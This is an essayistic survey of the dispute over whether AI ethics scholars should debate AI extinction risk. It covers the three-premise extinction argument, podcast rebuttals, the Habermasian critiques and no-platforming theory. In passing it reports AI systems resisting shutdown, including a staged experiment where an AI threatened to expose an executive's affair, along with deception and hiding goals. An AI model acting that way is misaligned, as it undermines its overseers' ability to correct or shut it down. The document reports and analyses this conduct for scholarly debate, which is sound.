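# Refusing to Debate AI Extinction Risk on Its Own Terms

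## The extinction argument and the two groups who disagree about discussing it

For more than a decade, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity. A separate dispute is whether critics of that idea should debate it at all, at least on its proponents' terms. Some scholars who study AI's current harms, such as discrimination and the exploitation of workers, decline to do so. They argue that a debate lends legitimacy to speculation, that rebutting the argument means accepting its framing, and that there is too much material to answer, much of it on blogs, for a fair exchange. Many researchers who take the danger seriously respond that critics who won't engage with the argument have in effect conceded it.

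### The argument in three premises

The extinction argument is the argument that AI far more capable than people, with goals that its makers failed to align with human interests, could end humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A shorter statement comes from the mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. It comes down to this:

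1. People can build a machine that is vastly superior to humans in the cognitive abilities that matter for taking over the world.
2. They can do so in the not-too-distant future.
3. Unless its makers take care to align its goals with human values, the machine may develop very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare.

The conclusion is that if developers keep building more capable AI without solving the problem in premise 3, they risk creating a superintelligence whose conflict with people could end humanity.

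Premise 1 rests mainly on a comparison with evolution. Evolution produced human intelligence by a crude local search, and Häggström thinks it bizarre to suppose that such a process found the best possible brain. Engineers have evolutionary methods too, and they can also use the brain as a template. Anyone who accepts that intelligence is a kind of information processing that needs nothing supernatural is then close to accepting premise 1. One way to reject the premise is to insist that only biological things can be intelligent, which Häggström calls extremely speculative.

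Premise 2 is a forecast, so the evidence for it keeps changing. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra compared trends in computing with estimates of what the human brain does, and her median date was about three decades away. By June 2024, when Häggström wrote, many estimates had dropped below ten years, especially among people in and around the leading AI companies. He grants that comparing an AI's strengths with a person's is difficult, and claims only that the uncertainty doesn't justify assuming that such AI is decades away or impossible.

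Two theses support premise 3, both from work by Steve Omohundro and Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis is that a machine of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, so a very clever machine might want only to make paperclips. The instrumental convergence thesis is that machines with quite different final goals would still try to stay switched on, gain resources, keep their goals unchanged, and hide their intentions until they are strong enough to act, because doing these things helps achieve nearly any goal. Müller and Cannon objected in 2021 that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out that killing people for the sake of paperclips is wrong. Häggström replies that they conflate facts and values, and that nothing guarantees that a machine would share this value, however clever it was. He concedes that nobody has proved premise 3.

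The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that an AI with hostile goals would be able to act on them. A common objection is that a program that only produces text cannot do much in the physical world. Häggström answers that it could act through people by deceiving and persuading them. He points to two episodes with GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, one involving a CAPTCHA (the puzzle websites use to keep bots out) and the other insider trading, though he calls both isolated and relatively harmless.

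The three premises show only that a superintelligence built with current methods could escape control and drive humanity extinct. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pioneer of the field, holds the much stronger view that any such superintelligence will do so, as Roytburg and Miller (2025) summarise in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. A critic who shows that catastrophe is improbable has therefore answered Yudkowsky but not Häggström, unless the probability is so low that nobody need act on it.

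### Two loosely bounded groups

AI safety researchers work mainly on keeping highly capable AI under human control, while AI ethics scholars focus mainly on present harms such as discrimination, labour exploitation and concentrated power. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), both fields were substantially formalised in the mid-2010s, when organisations were putting AI systems to practical use, though both have older roots in the ethics of technology and in safety engineering.

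Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writing on extinction first motivated safety research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) then gave engineers a list of technical problems to work on, such as how to stop a system from gaming its reward. Ethics scholars began with systems already in use. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) trace the ethics field to empirical studies of discrimination, such as the unequal error rates of face-analysis software and a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. The two groups therefore tend to explain failures differently. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers look for a badly specified objective, whereas ethics scholars look for historical inequities that the system and the institutions around it reproduce on a larger scale.

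These labels are rough. Roytburg and Miller took 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them by keyword, and mapped who had written with whom. They found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties joined authors of the same type. Yet of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, 51% had a mixed record. The share who really work in both fields is probably lower, because a single stray keyword can classify an author as mixed, but the figure is not consistent with two completely separate groups.

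Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, go further and treat the two camps as stereotypes that influence the debate but describe it poorly. They list people who fit neither: security professionals, open-source developers, regulators, start-up investors, and the "e/acc" movement, whose members want AI to advance as fast as possible. They also find that both the political left and right include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who do not.

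The names for the two groups are poor as well. "Ethics" is misleading, they argue, because concern for people in the distant future is itself a position in moral philosophy. "Safety" is misleading if it covers only extinction, since biased policing is a safety issue for the people who suffer it. "Near-term" and "long-term" don't help much either. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, a paper from January 2020, already criticised people for over-emphasising that distinction, and Häggström proposes dropping it because by 2024 many leading experts thought the supposedly long-term event might come within the decade.

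### The letters of 2023

The two groups had disagreed for several years before most of the public heard about the dispute. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published its Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

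Some of the sharpest criticism of the March letter came from researchers who also wanted to restrain the industry. Bristow and colleagues recount that these researchers thought the letter drew attention to speculative risks and away from harms that AI companies were already causing. Häggström reports a surge of such complaints after the two letters. In an editorial headline, *Nature* told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday, and Meredith Whittaker, whom Häggström counts among the AI ethicists, called the danger "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". On the other side, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that digital intelligence much smarter than people was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. He added that people needed to confront bias and discrimination urgently. Häggström quotes that clause, but Silva and Oduro leave it out.

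Some observers described the quarrel as a schism. Emily M. Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, rejected the word in a July 2023 post titled *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*. A schism divides a body that was once whole, and she objects that the two groups had no such shared past. The history mostly supports her. Roytburg and Miller describe two separate lineages, although they use the word "schism" themselves. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* places everyone who works on safe and beneficial AI in one growing community, but one paper's grouping is weak evidence against her.

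Bender was concerned with more than terminology. Bristow and colleagues cite her post for the view that elites fixate on extinction because AI is unlikely to harm them until it has harmed everyone else. A month later, in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023), an opinion piece for *Scientific American*, she argued for regulation based on research into real harms. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna have since argued on KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, that those who promote AI and those who predict doom from it are two sides of one coin. On that view, safety researchers belong with the industry's promoters, and ethics scholars never split from the safety researchers because the two were never one group.

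Bristow and colleagues also set out what each stereotyped camp holds against the other, and the ethics side has more complaints. Its members say safety researchers take hype about the technology at face value, fail to describe how AI would threaten human existence, and assign probabilities to catastrophes without data. They think the safety community, mostly highly educated white men from fairly affluent secular backgrounds, is too uniform to represent the rest of society. Some trace its ideology to eugenics. Others object to conflicts of interest among political advisers, or to the focus on extinction drawing money, students and official attention away from present harms. They also resent safety researchers who have belittled their work, for instance as "pet issues".

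Safety researchers mainly complain that ethics scholars dismiss the danger without sound arguments and use pejoratives, calling language models "spicy autocorrect" and the worry itself fearmongering, a fetish or a pseudo-religion. They also call the charge of a corrupt ideology unfair, and some outsiders agree with them that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. Roytburg and Miller record a more practical complaint, that calls for justice or inclusion give engineers too little to build with. Some charges can't be traced to a person because Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references to protect individuals.

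Only one of the ethics side's complaints, that the evidence is weak, bears on whether premises 1 to 3 are true. Someone could accept all the complaints about ideology, social make-up and money and still believe the conclusion. This gives safety researchers a reason to regard those complaints as evasions. An ethics scholar may reply that she objects to holding the debate and was never trying to refute a premise.

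### What "on its own terms" means

Debating the extinction argument on its own terms means accepting the question's wording, its assumptions, and the kind of reply that counts as an answer. A person can accept some of these and refuse others.

The two groups use the word "existential" differently. Safety researchers use "existential risk" for human extinction, while ethics scholars, as Bristow and colleagues note in their glossary, also use "existential" for threats to the existence of particular people or communities. A panel on "the existential risk from AI" therefore assumes from the start whose existence is at stake. Silva and Oduro go furthest, arguing that the accepted scope of "safety" determines whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias, and that anti-Blackness should count as catastrophe.

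Suppose next that a moderator asks how people should keep control of superintelligent AI. The question presupposes that such AI is coming, as Premises 1 and 2 assert, and any direct answer seems to accept this. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives an example of ethics research that rejects the safety framing outright on this ground, arguing that worry about loss of control presumes a functionality that deployed systems often lack. A safety researcher can answer that the premises concern future systems, so the failures of present ones are evidence about how soon such AI might arrive but hardly about whether anyone could build it. Such outright rejection is rare in print. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model sort 3,536 papers by how they treat the other field, and found open confrontation in 1.48% of the ethics papers and 0.34% of the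 safety papers. These percentages are approximate, because the two researchers' own readings at first agreed only moderately with the model's.

The two groups also disagree about what counts as an answer. Häggström expects ethics scholars who oppose the concern about extinction to explain why the arguments for it are flawed and why the risk is negligible or nonexistent. He wants an object-level rebuttal, which identifies a false or unsupported premise and explains what is wrong with it. Others ask for a person's "p(doom)", their own estimate of the probability of catastrophe, though Bristow and colleagues note that people across the spectrum criticise the term as subjective and unscientific. An ethics scholar might instead reply that talk of extinction serves technology companies because it makes their products sound powerful and steers regulators away from copyright and surveillance. This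 reframes the question, replacing it with one she thinks people should be asking. Her reply contains neither a rebuttal nor a probability, and a safety researcher will probably say that she has changed the subject.

### The debate in late 2026

By August 2026, according to *Studying People to Study AI*, some scholars who work across both communities were increasingly trying to map and close the gap between them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh wrote in the October 2026 version of their paper that the divide had dominated public and policy discussion of AI. Yet they classed 95.4% of the papers they classified as "disengagement", which includes every paper that never mentions the other field, as most do not. In November 2026 Silva and Oduro reported that safety research had grown from 0.5% of accepted papers at ten leading conferences in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics, and they called safety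 the dominant framing for assessing AI. Their count includes all work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, so it shows the field's growth but gives little indication of how many of its researchers discuss extinction.

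## What counts as a principled refusal

Most of the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed as "disengagement" don't refuse anything. Nobody asked the authors of a paper on biased hiring software whether AI could end humanity, and they had no particular reason to raise it. To refuse, a person has to face a question and turn it down. Her refusal is principled if it meets three conditions:

1. She declines the question as posed.
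2. She gives a reason.
3. The reason would still hold if she had a good rebuttal.

Suppose a university invites an ethics scholar to argue about whether AI will drive humanity extinct. She declines because a public debate would make the idea look more respectable than it is. That reason holds whether she would win or lose, so her refusal is principled. If she instead declines because she has never read Bostrom and wouldn't know where to start, that reason no longer holds once she has read him and worked out an answer, and a safety researcher can reasonably ask her to learn the argument.

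A speaker whose calendar is full would decline the debate however good her rebuttal was, but a scheduling conflict isn't a principle. She doesn't object to the question and would presumably debate it on another date, so she hasn't declined it as posed.

The definition concerns the reason a person states for refusing, whatever her motives. A scholar who refuses because she expects to lose can give a reason that would apply equally well if she were sure of winning, and outsiders have few ways to tell the difference. They can check whether she sticks to the reason when it counts against a view she likes. A principled refusal can also be mistaken, since a person can sincerely hold a reason that is wrong. An opponent's report that somebody "won't engage" can't establish a principled refusal, because the definition requires a reason in the person's own words.

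### Ridicule and rebuttal on a podcast

In late April 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation". Its speakers included Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and the AI researcher David Krueger. On 4 May, Bender and Hanna (2026) played clips from the panel on their podcast, pausing to comment, in an episode called *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*. Their guest, Maréchal, works on technology policy at Northeastern University. None of the panel's speakers took part in the episode.

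Much of the hour is ridicule. The hosts mock the way Tegmark blows into his microphone, and Bender suggests that Krueger get "citation needed" tattooed on his forehead. Ridicule counts as a principled refusal only if the speaker gives a reason, and as an object-level rebuttal only if the speaker identifies a faulty premise. Timnit Gebru, who founded the institute where Hanna directs research, offered a purer example of ridicule on 1 April 2024, when she and Hanna announced on air, as an April Fool's joke, that they were going all in on AI safety. The joke didn't address the extinction argument.

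The 2026 episode included substantive disagreement as well as jokes. Krueger told the panel that he would be surprised if superintelligence took 20 years to arrive. Bender said she would be surprised too, because she thinks it is "never gonna happen". She was denying premise 2, the forecast that such machines are not far off, and perhaps premise 1 as well, but she gave no argument at that point.

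Hanna then challenged the evidence for the forecast. She cited a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It reported scores on SWE-bench, a test of whether a model can fix real software problems. Claude 2 scored about 2% in late 2023, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. Hanna objected that success on such tests doesn't show that a system can do the corresponding work in the world, and Bender added that companies don't disclose their training data, which may include the test problems. If they are right, the rising scores are weaker evidence for premise 2 than Clark supposes. Their objection doesn't address whether anyone could eventually build a superintelligence.

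They also disputed one piece of evidence for premise 3. Tegmark described an experiment in which an AI learned that an executive was going to shut it down, discovered from his emails that he was having an affair, and threatened to expose him. Tegmark took this to confirm Omohundro's prediction that an AI with almost any goal would resist being switched off. Bender replied that the company had been writing interactive fiction with Claude and that Claude had produced text to match. The reply has some force, since a model in a staged scenario may be continuing a story. But Bender describes AI agents as text generators that people have connected to other software, which then takes "random actions" in the world. A safety researcher could accept that description and still worry about an agent that continued the same story while connected to a real email account.

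Other exchanges concerned analogies. Tegmark invited listeners to visit a zoo and notice that the smartest species isn't the one in the cages. Hanna doubted that anyone can rank intelligence that way, or that greater intelligence is what leads one species to dominate another, and Bender pointed out that viruses and bacteria can kill people without being intelligent. Her example shows that a threat needn't be intelligent, but Tegmark only has to claim that great intelligence would be enough to make something a threat. Maréchal objected to comparing AI with nuclear weapons because those weapons exist and nobody thinks a bomb makes its own decisions. Bender objected that arms treaties limit what governments themselves do, while an AI treaty would have governments promise to regulate companies. Her objection is about the remedy, so someone could accept it along with all three premises.

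Maréchal came closest to disputing premise 1 when she rejected the idea that machines could do everything a person does. She listed parts of her own job, such as mentoring people, negotiating, and judging which argument will persuade which audience. It would matter if machines could never do these things, because Häggström's account of how text could lead to catastrophe depends on machines deceiving and persuading people. But she describes her work alongside the software available to her now, and premise 1 is about what people can build.

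So Bender and Hanna did not refuse the question in this episode, because they and their guest answered it, sometimes by assertion and sometimes with reasons. Krueger and Tegmark were not there to reply, so the audience didn't hear Krueger defend his forecast or Tegmark explain why he trusted the experiment. That made the critique one-sided, but it still contained object-level rebuttals, and a safety researcher can learn from it much of what these critics think is wrong with the argument.

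### Declining a person, a format or a fee

According to *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023), a magazine profile, Bender won't converse with "people who won't posit my humanity as an axiom in the conversation". Her reason doesn't depend on how well she debates, but the rule excludes a type of opponent rather than a topic. She would refuse to discuss either extinction or grammar with such a person, and the rule leaves her free to discuss both with anyone else. She has also answered someone close to that type. After a 2022 lecture in Toronto, a man in the audience asked why she treated being human as special, since his dog was pretty great and some humans were awful. She told him that people are owed a certain moral respect simply because they are human.

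A related objection is to a particular question, whoever asks it. In 2021 Bender and her co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability without reference to meaning. People often ask her in return whether humans aren't stochastic parrots too. In slides from a talk, Bender (2024) calls this inherently dehumanizing, because the person asking surely perceives his own agency when he speaks but casts doubt on hers. Her objection would apply however easily she could answer him, and as a linguist she has published at length on how people use language. Anyone who declined the question on that ground would be making a principled refusal. But the question is about human minds, and a person could fully share her objection and still believe that AI might end humanity.

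Her University of Washington contact page, *Contacting Me*, contains no general ban on debating. On it, she welcomes speaking invitations and describes talking to the media as part of her job, though she declines students' interview requests for class projects and limits her online talks to about one a month. This is weak evidence that she doesn't avoid public argument, since few academics would think to list debates on such a page.

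A user of LessWrong, an online forum where many people who worry about AI extinction write, once offered scholars on the ethics side between $20 and $100 to explain why they didn't regard stopping AI from wiping people out as a real and urgent problem. The post called them the DAIR or "Stochastic Parrots" school, after the institute that Gebru founded and Bender's paper, and named Bender, Gebru, Margaret Mitchell, Melanie Mitchell and Émile Torres. They had to give arguments about the risk itself. These didn't have to change the user's mind, but clearer and more persuasive arguments would earn more, as would better-known scholars. When somebody suggested opening the offer to all sceptics, the user declined, having already seen plenty of such arguments from others and wanting to know what this school would argue.

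Torres responded by recommending their own book, where they had set out the arguments, and the user promised to judge it once a library copy became available. Referring a questioner to a published reply counts as an answer, though an inconvenient one, because the person has declined only to write it out again for a small fee. Whether the book rebuts the extinction argument depends on its contents.

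Nothing in the thread shows that the other four saw the offer, or why they might have ignored it. Without a stated reason, there is no principled refusal to assess. Whether anyone may infer from their silence that they had no good answer is a separate question. The silence could have ordinary explanations. Bender's contact page lists a consulting fee of $2,000 an hour for start-ups, so the maximum bounty would cover three minutes of her time. Melanie Mitchell has argued the question publicly, opposing the claim that AI research poses an existential threat at the Munk Debate of June 2023, as *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* recounts.

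Another forum user suggested that the scholars have no objection to the mechanism of the extinction argument, but see it as an attempt to manipulate them out of progress on their own causes, and so don't engage with it seriously. If Gebru or Bender gave that reason for declining a debate, her refusal would meet the definition, because a person can refuse to let others manipulate her whether or not she could beat them in an argument. But this was a stranger's guess about their motives. The bounty's author thanked the commenter but didn't pay, because the commenter wasn't one of the ethics scholars in question.

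### Calling it the wrong question

In late 2023 Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, asked the guests at one of his forums on AI for their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)". Hanna told KQED that asking for p(doom) was "the wrong question". She reframed the discussion around harms that are already happening: sexual deepfakes of adults and children, automated weapons targeting in Gaza, and software that evaluates students' exams.

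Reframing and principled refusal often occur together, and Hanna's remark comes close to being both. She declines the question as posed, for a reason she could give even if she had a refutation of the extinction argument. Her reason does depend on a judgement about that argument, however. If the chance of extinction were one in five, sexual deepfakes would still be urgent, but a senator would hardly be wrong to ask about p(doom). Anyone who says the question distracts from more pressing problems is already assuming the probability is low. A safety researcher is entitled to ask Hanna why she thinks so, and she can answer without giving a number or sharing a stage with anyone.

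People in the AI industry give this reason too. In June 2023 Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called it "an absurd use of our time" to spend all of it debating whether a superintelligence would wipe out the species. Nick Clegg, then in charge of global affairs at Meta, warned that November against letting speculative predictions crowd out nearer challenges. Both men worked for companies with a commercial interest in what regulators worry about, which is grounds for examining their motives but doesn't make the reason any better or worse. Gomez objected to spending all of our time on the subject. He didn't turn down a debate, and someone who agreed with him could still take part in one.

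People who share a complaint can also want opposite things. *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (Meyer, 2023) compares Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the Signal messaging app, with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Like many critics of large technology companies, Andreessen faulted those who warn of extinction, calling their position "non-scientific". He concluded that everyone should build AI as fast as possible, whereas Whittaker sees the whole push for AI as a continuation of the industry's assault on people's rights.

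Whittaker's own remarks fall into more than one category. When Hinton left Google in May 2023 to warn about AI, Whittaker told Fast Company that his alarm was a distraction from more pressing threats, which is reframing. In Berlin a month later she answered the question, saying there was no evidence that AI "is on the brink of malevolent superintelligence or ever will be". Her claim that superintelligence isn't imminent bears on premise 2, and "ever" extends it to premise 1, which the safety side supports with its comparison to evolution. Her rebuttal is thin because she judged the evidence without going through it.

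After the Berlin speech, Meyer asked her whether she saw any good uses for current AI. She replied that people could float "a billion hypotheticals", but that they shouldn't pin their hopes on ones with no basis in the incentives that drive the companies. She was as impatient with hopeful speculation as with the frightening kind, which is some evidence that her dislike of hypotheticals is a real commitment and not just a way to escape one argument. Neither she nor Gebru appears to have said publicly that she turned down a particular debate about extinction.

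Someone can also reframe the debate without refusing to take part in it. In a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, which scrutinises automated systems, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that they take long-term risks from highly powerful AI seriously. They object that superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) receive outsized attention while highly capable models already need urgent governance. Someone who holds that view can discuss extinction whenever it comes up and dispute only how much of the agenda it deserves.

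### One person, several questions

On 25 March 2025 Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck before an audience in California. Bubeck works at OpenAI and was the lead author of a 2023 paper claiming that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. The question, according to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), was whether large language models understand or merely mimic their training data.

Bender argued that language models don't understand language. People rely on context and on cues from the speaker, whereas a model's training gives it only the form of the words. In her view, a chatbot seems to make sense because the reader is making sense of its output. She called the opposite view an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence from open data. Bubeck thought that whether a model understands depends on who is judging. He said benchmarks measure progress but can't show understanding,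 which people have to judge by probing how deep a system can go.

In that debate, Bender wouldn't use the term "artificial intelligence" and spoke of "automation" instead. When the moderator, Eliza Strickland of the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, asked whether current systems justify the hype about AGI, Bubeck called AGI plausible. Bender objected to the assumption that it lies in the future, but she carried on with the debate. In her closing statement she urged people to practise refusal, by which she meant saying no to synthetic text in schools, healthcare and the courts. Refusing to use a product in this way has no bearing on whether to debate a claim.

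Weil reports that Bender had taken part in a similar debate in July 2022, on a conference panel with Christopher Manning, a Stanford computer scientist who thinks a word's meaning is simply a description of the contexts in which it appears. They disagreed about how children learn language and, towards the end, about why anyone is building these machines. Bender thought that too much effort was going into autonomous machines and too little into useful tools.

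These debates don't substitute for one about extinction, because the extinction argument requires a machine with the abilities needed to take over the world, whether or not it understands anything in Bender's sense. But they show that she will argue in public with well-informed opponents about what AI can do.

Bender and Hanna have also criticized the idea of AGI in print. Bender's University of Washington publications list includes "The Myth of AGI," from June 2025, and a book excerpt on the same subject published that week. She has engaged with the question of whether chatbots understand, and she has answered the question of whether superintelligence is coming, in writing and on her podcast, if sometimes curtly. The charge that she refuses to engage is therefore too broad, though it has some truth for p(doom), because she and Hanna reject that question.

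After telling KQED that p(doom) was the wrong thing to ask, Hanna also spent part of the May 2026 episode disputing another of Clark's numbers, his estimate of at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement. She objected that he had pulled the figure out of nowhere. A safety researcher might rest premise 2 on that forecast, and Hanna didn't need a probability of her own to dispute the support for it.

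## Whether debating a claim makes it respectable

Hanna rejected the question about p(doom) because she thought senators should be asking about other things. Some critics have a different worry, about what a debate does to the people watching it. If a university puts a safety researcher and an ethics scholar on the same stage, the audience may conclude that human extinction is a serious possibility simply because the university thought it worth an evening. That could happen even if the safety researcher loses. This is the legitimation argument, and it has four premises:

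1. The claim that AI could end humanity is speculative.
2. A public debate signals that both sides are credible.
3. That signal leads more people to believe the claim, or gives it more weight in policy.
4. This harm is greater than the good a rebuttal would do.

A refusal on these grounds would be principled whether or not the premises are true.

### From a guess to an assumption

Ethics scholars have mostly made this argument about public discussion in general. In their position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp describe how people start by saying that AGI has some probability of arriving, but soon treat its arrival as a fact to which policy has to adapt, rather than one of several outcomes that governments could promote or prevent. The public then asks how to align a superintelligence it assumes is coming, instead of what kinds of AI it wants. Funding shifts too, and they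 cite the $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in the effective altruism movement, had directed to safety research on alignment.

They come closest to refusing debate when they write that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" while longtermism dominates. Longtermists hold that the effects of our actions on the far future should matter most in decisions today. They can multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost endless number of future people, and no present injustice can outweigh the result. This is a fair reason not to argue about priorities with a strict longtermist, whose method settles the answer in advance. It is a weaker reason not to argue about extinction, because AI that killed everyone would kill some eight billion people alive now, and a person can worry about them without accepting longtermism.

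Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024), in *Talking existential risk into being*, develop the argument furthest. They start from the idea that the way people talk about a technology influences how others build, regulate and pay for it, so anyone who controls the discussion gains some indirect control over what other people do. They share the familiar worry that attention and funding would be diverted to "hypothetical risks of a hypothetical technology".

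The three scholars judge the extinction argument by three conditions borrowed from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. A speaker who wants to reach an understanding with others says something true, says it sincerely, and respects the norms that apply. A speaker who fails any of these conditions may be playing what Habermas calls a strategic game, influencing people by something other than a better argument. The scholars conclude that the extinction argument fails all three.

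They also dispute the premise that people can build a machine more intelligent than themselves. They say it relies on reductionism, the view that physics can ultimately explain everything, including minds. Following the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker, they accuse reductionists of the mereological fallacy, which is attributing to a part what only the whole can do. On this view, it is a mistake to say that a brain sees, because only the person does. They add that nobody could explain the 2008 financial crisis in terms of particles.

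This rebuttal addresses the argument itself but only partly answers it. The scholars treat consciousness and intelligence almost as one thing, but a machine with no inner life could still plan better than people. They also admit that research on both is continuing, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the argument isn't scientifically valid.

On sincerity, the scholars point out that OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of extinction while building the technology, and that OpenAI lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI law. Elon Musk signed the letter calling for a pause while apparently investing in an AI company of his own. The scholars concede that some people who warn of extinction believe what they say, and that they can't know anyone's motives. On norms, they object that the argument depends on longtermism and on Western ideas about individual freedom. The objection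 about longtermism has the same weakness as before, because the extinction argument doesn't need it.

Their article only partly supports refusing to debate. They write that talk of extinction by intelligent machines "is not something that should be pursued", but they ask for "rational and transparent communication" in its place. Habermas's ideal of such communication is an argument among everyone concerned. They also explain at length why the claim is wrong before advising people to drop it.

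Westerstrand and colleagues' best evidence that the claim has gained weight in policy comes from Britain. In September 2023 the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the UN General Assembly that the warnings were not science fiction. He quoted the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, admitted that he was no expert, and said that governments would ignore "this expert consensus" at their citizens' peril. They object that Dowden left out the many experts who disagree. They add that the government disbanded its independent advisory board on AI ethics that month without announcing it, and that a technology investor who had written about "God-like AI" was in charge of the new taskforce on advanced AI.

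However, Dowden cited a signed statement as his authority, not a debate. Several hundred experts had put their names to it, and an ethics scholar couldn't have stopped them by declining to debate. If anything, a well-publicised debate between experts would have made it harder for Dowden to call their view a consensus.

### Creationists, climate deniers and the value of an invitation

The best-known precedent is biologists' refusal to debate creationists. Creationists have sought out debates with high-profile scientists so they could later say they had debated them. A creationist benefits just by taking part, and may even win, because presentation counts for as much as substance on a stage.

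The philosopher Neil Levy makes this point about creationists and has a theory to explain it. His *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position* (2019) distinguishes first-order evidence, which bears directly on whether a claim is true, from higher-order evidence, which concerns how people came to believe it. Suppose somebody finds the case for flying to Las Vegas tonight very convincing and then remembers that he is drunk. Being drunk is not evidence about Las Vegas, but it is a good reason to distrust his judgement about going.

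Levy argues that an invitation to speak is also higher-order evidence, since it suggests that the speaker is competent, sincere, and worth hearing. The evidence is stronger when the host is more selective and more prestigious. A speaker chosen by TED gains a lot of credibility, while someone on a soapbox in Hyde Park, who has selected himself, gains none and may even look like a crank. Levy gives the example of *Root Cause*, a documentary that promotes the discredited view that root-canal treatment causes cancer. Being on Netflix made it look a little more credible than being on YouTube would have.

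A rebuttal can't cancel the credibility that an invitation gives a speaker. If a university invites a climate change sceptic and a climate scientist in the audience refutes her, the audience still knows that the university invited her. Someone could undo the effect by showing that she had donated a large sum to the university, or that she was the dean's cousin. Levy therefore thinks that a host who has good reason to believe a speaker is wrong also has a reason not to invite her. In a journal article of the same year, *No-Platforming and Higher-Order Evidence, or Anti-Anti-No-Platforming*, he argues more cautiously that when an invitation would create misleading evidence, people may reasonably think that nobody should create it.

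Levy's account supports the premise that a debate signals credibility well, but he is writing about hosts, and an ethics scholar is usually a guest. If she declines an invitation, she can withhold only her own prestige, not the host university's. Withholding it matters when her reputation is much greater than her opponent's, as it was for the biologists. A well-known professor who debated the anonymous LessWrong user with the $100 bounty would give that user credibility, but she would add little to that of Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and whom people already take seriously.

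A refusal can also make a claim seem more credible. One reader told Levy that people whom universities turn away often present themselves as dissidents telling a forbidden truth. Levy agreed that this risk was real. He said that whether an appearance or a rejection confers more legitimacy was partly an empirical question, and he expected the answer to vary by issue.

Climate scientists and campaigners have made a similar case about broadcasting. Skeptical Science's *Reasons to avoid false balance and fake debates* warns that people who watch two sides argue over a complicated scientific question come away thinking that opinion is split 50:50. Journalists call this false balance when the evidence overwhelmingly favours one side. In 2018 the philosopher Rupert Read declined a BBC radio invitation to debate a climate change denier, and Chris Smith, a virologist and science podcaster, took his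 place.

### What the experiments measured

Psychologists have tested parts of the legitimation argument, though none of the experiments described here concerned AI. Derek Koehler of the University of Waterloo studied how well people can tell what experts think. He gave participants a numerical summary of the views of an expert panel, convened by the University of Chicago, on various economic questions. University of Waterloo staff wrote that participants struggled to understand the summary even when they saw the figures as graphs. According to Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance*, participants who read comments from individual experts were about one-third less likely to believe that the experts agreed. Koehler stressed that this finding concerned people's beliefs about the experts, not their beliefs about the issue itself.

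Imundo and Rapp (2021) ran three similar experiments about climate change. People who read a contrarian's view underestimated how much climate scientists agree, even when they also read the mainstream view and however expert the contrarian was. Reminding participants of the broader consensus was a partial remedy, because they then gave climate change deniers less weight (Northwestern University, 2022).

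These results support the premise about signalling quite well. Audiences that hear from two sides tend to infer that the experts are divided. Researchers in Germany tested more directly whether such audiences also move towards the minority view.

Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, invented a disease called dysomeria so that no participant would already have an opinion about it. In three laboratory experiments, 887 people, mostly students, read that a vaccine against it was available and recommended. They then watched a mock television discussion in which a denier questioned the vaccine's safety and the honesty of the health authorities. They rated the vaccine and their intention to get it before and after watching.

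The researchers varied whether a scientific advocate answered the denier or the advocates sat silent, and whether the panel had three advocates and three deniers or five advocates and one denier. In the second and third experiments, half the participants also read a short warning beforehand about false balance in the media.

In every experiment, support for vaccination fell after the discussion, but it fell less when an advocate answered. The warning also helped, though the effect was small. It accounted for about 2% to 4% of the variation in intention to vaccinate that the other factors didn't explain, compared with about 8% to 13% for a rebuttal. The warning's effect on general attitudes was clear in the second experiment but not in the third.

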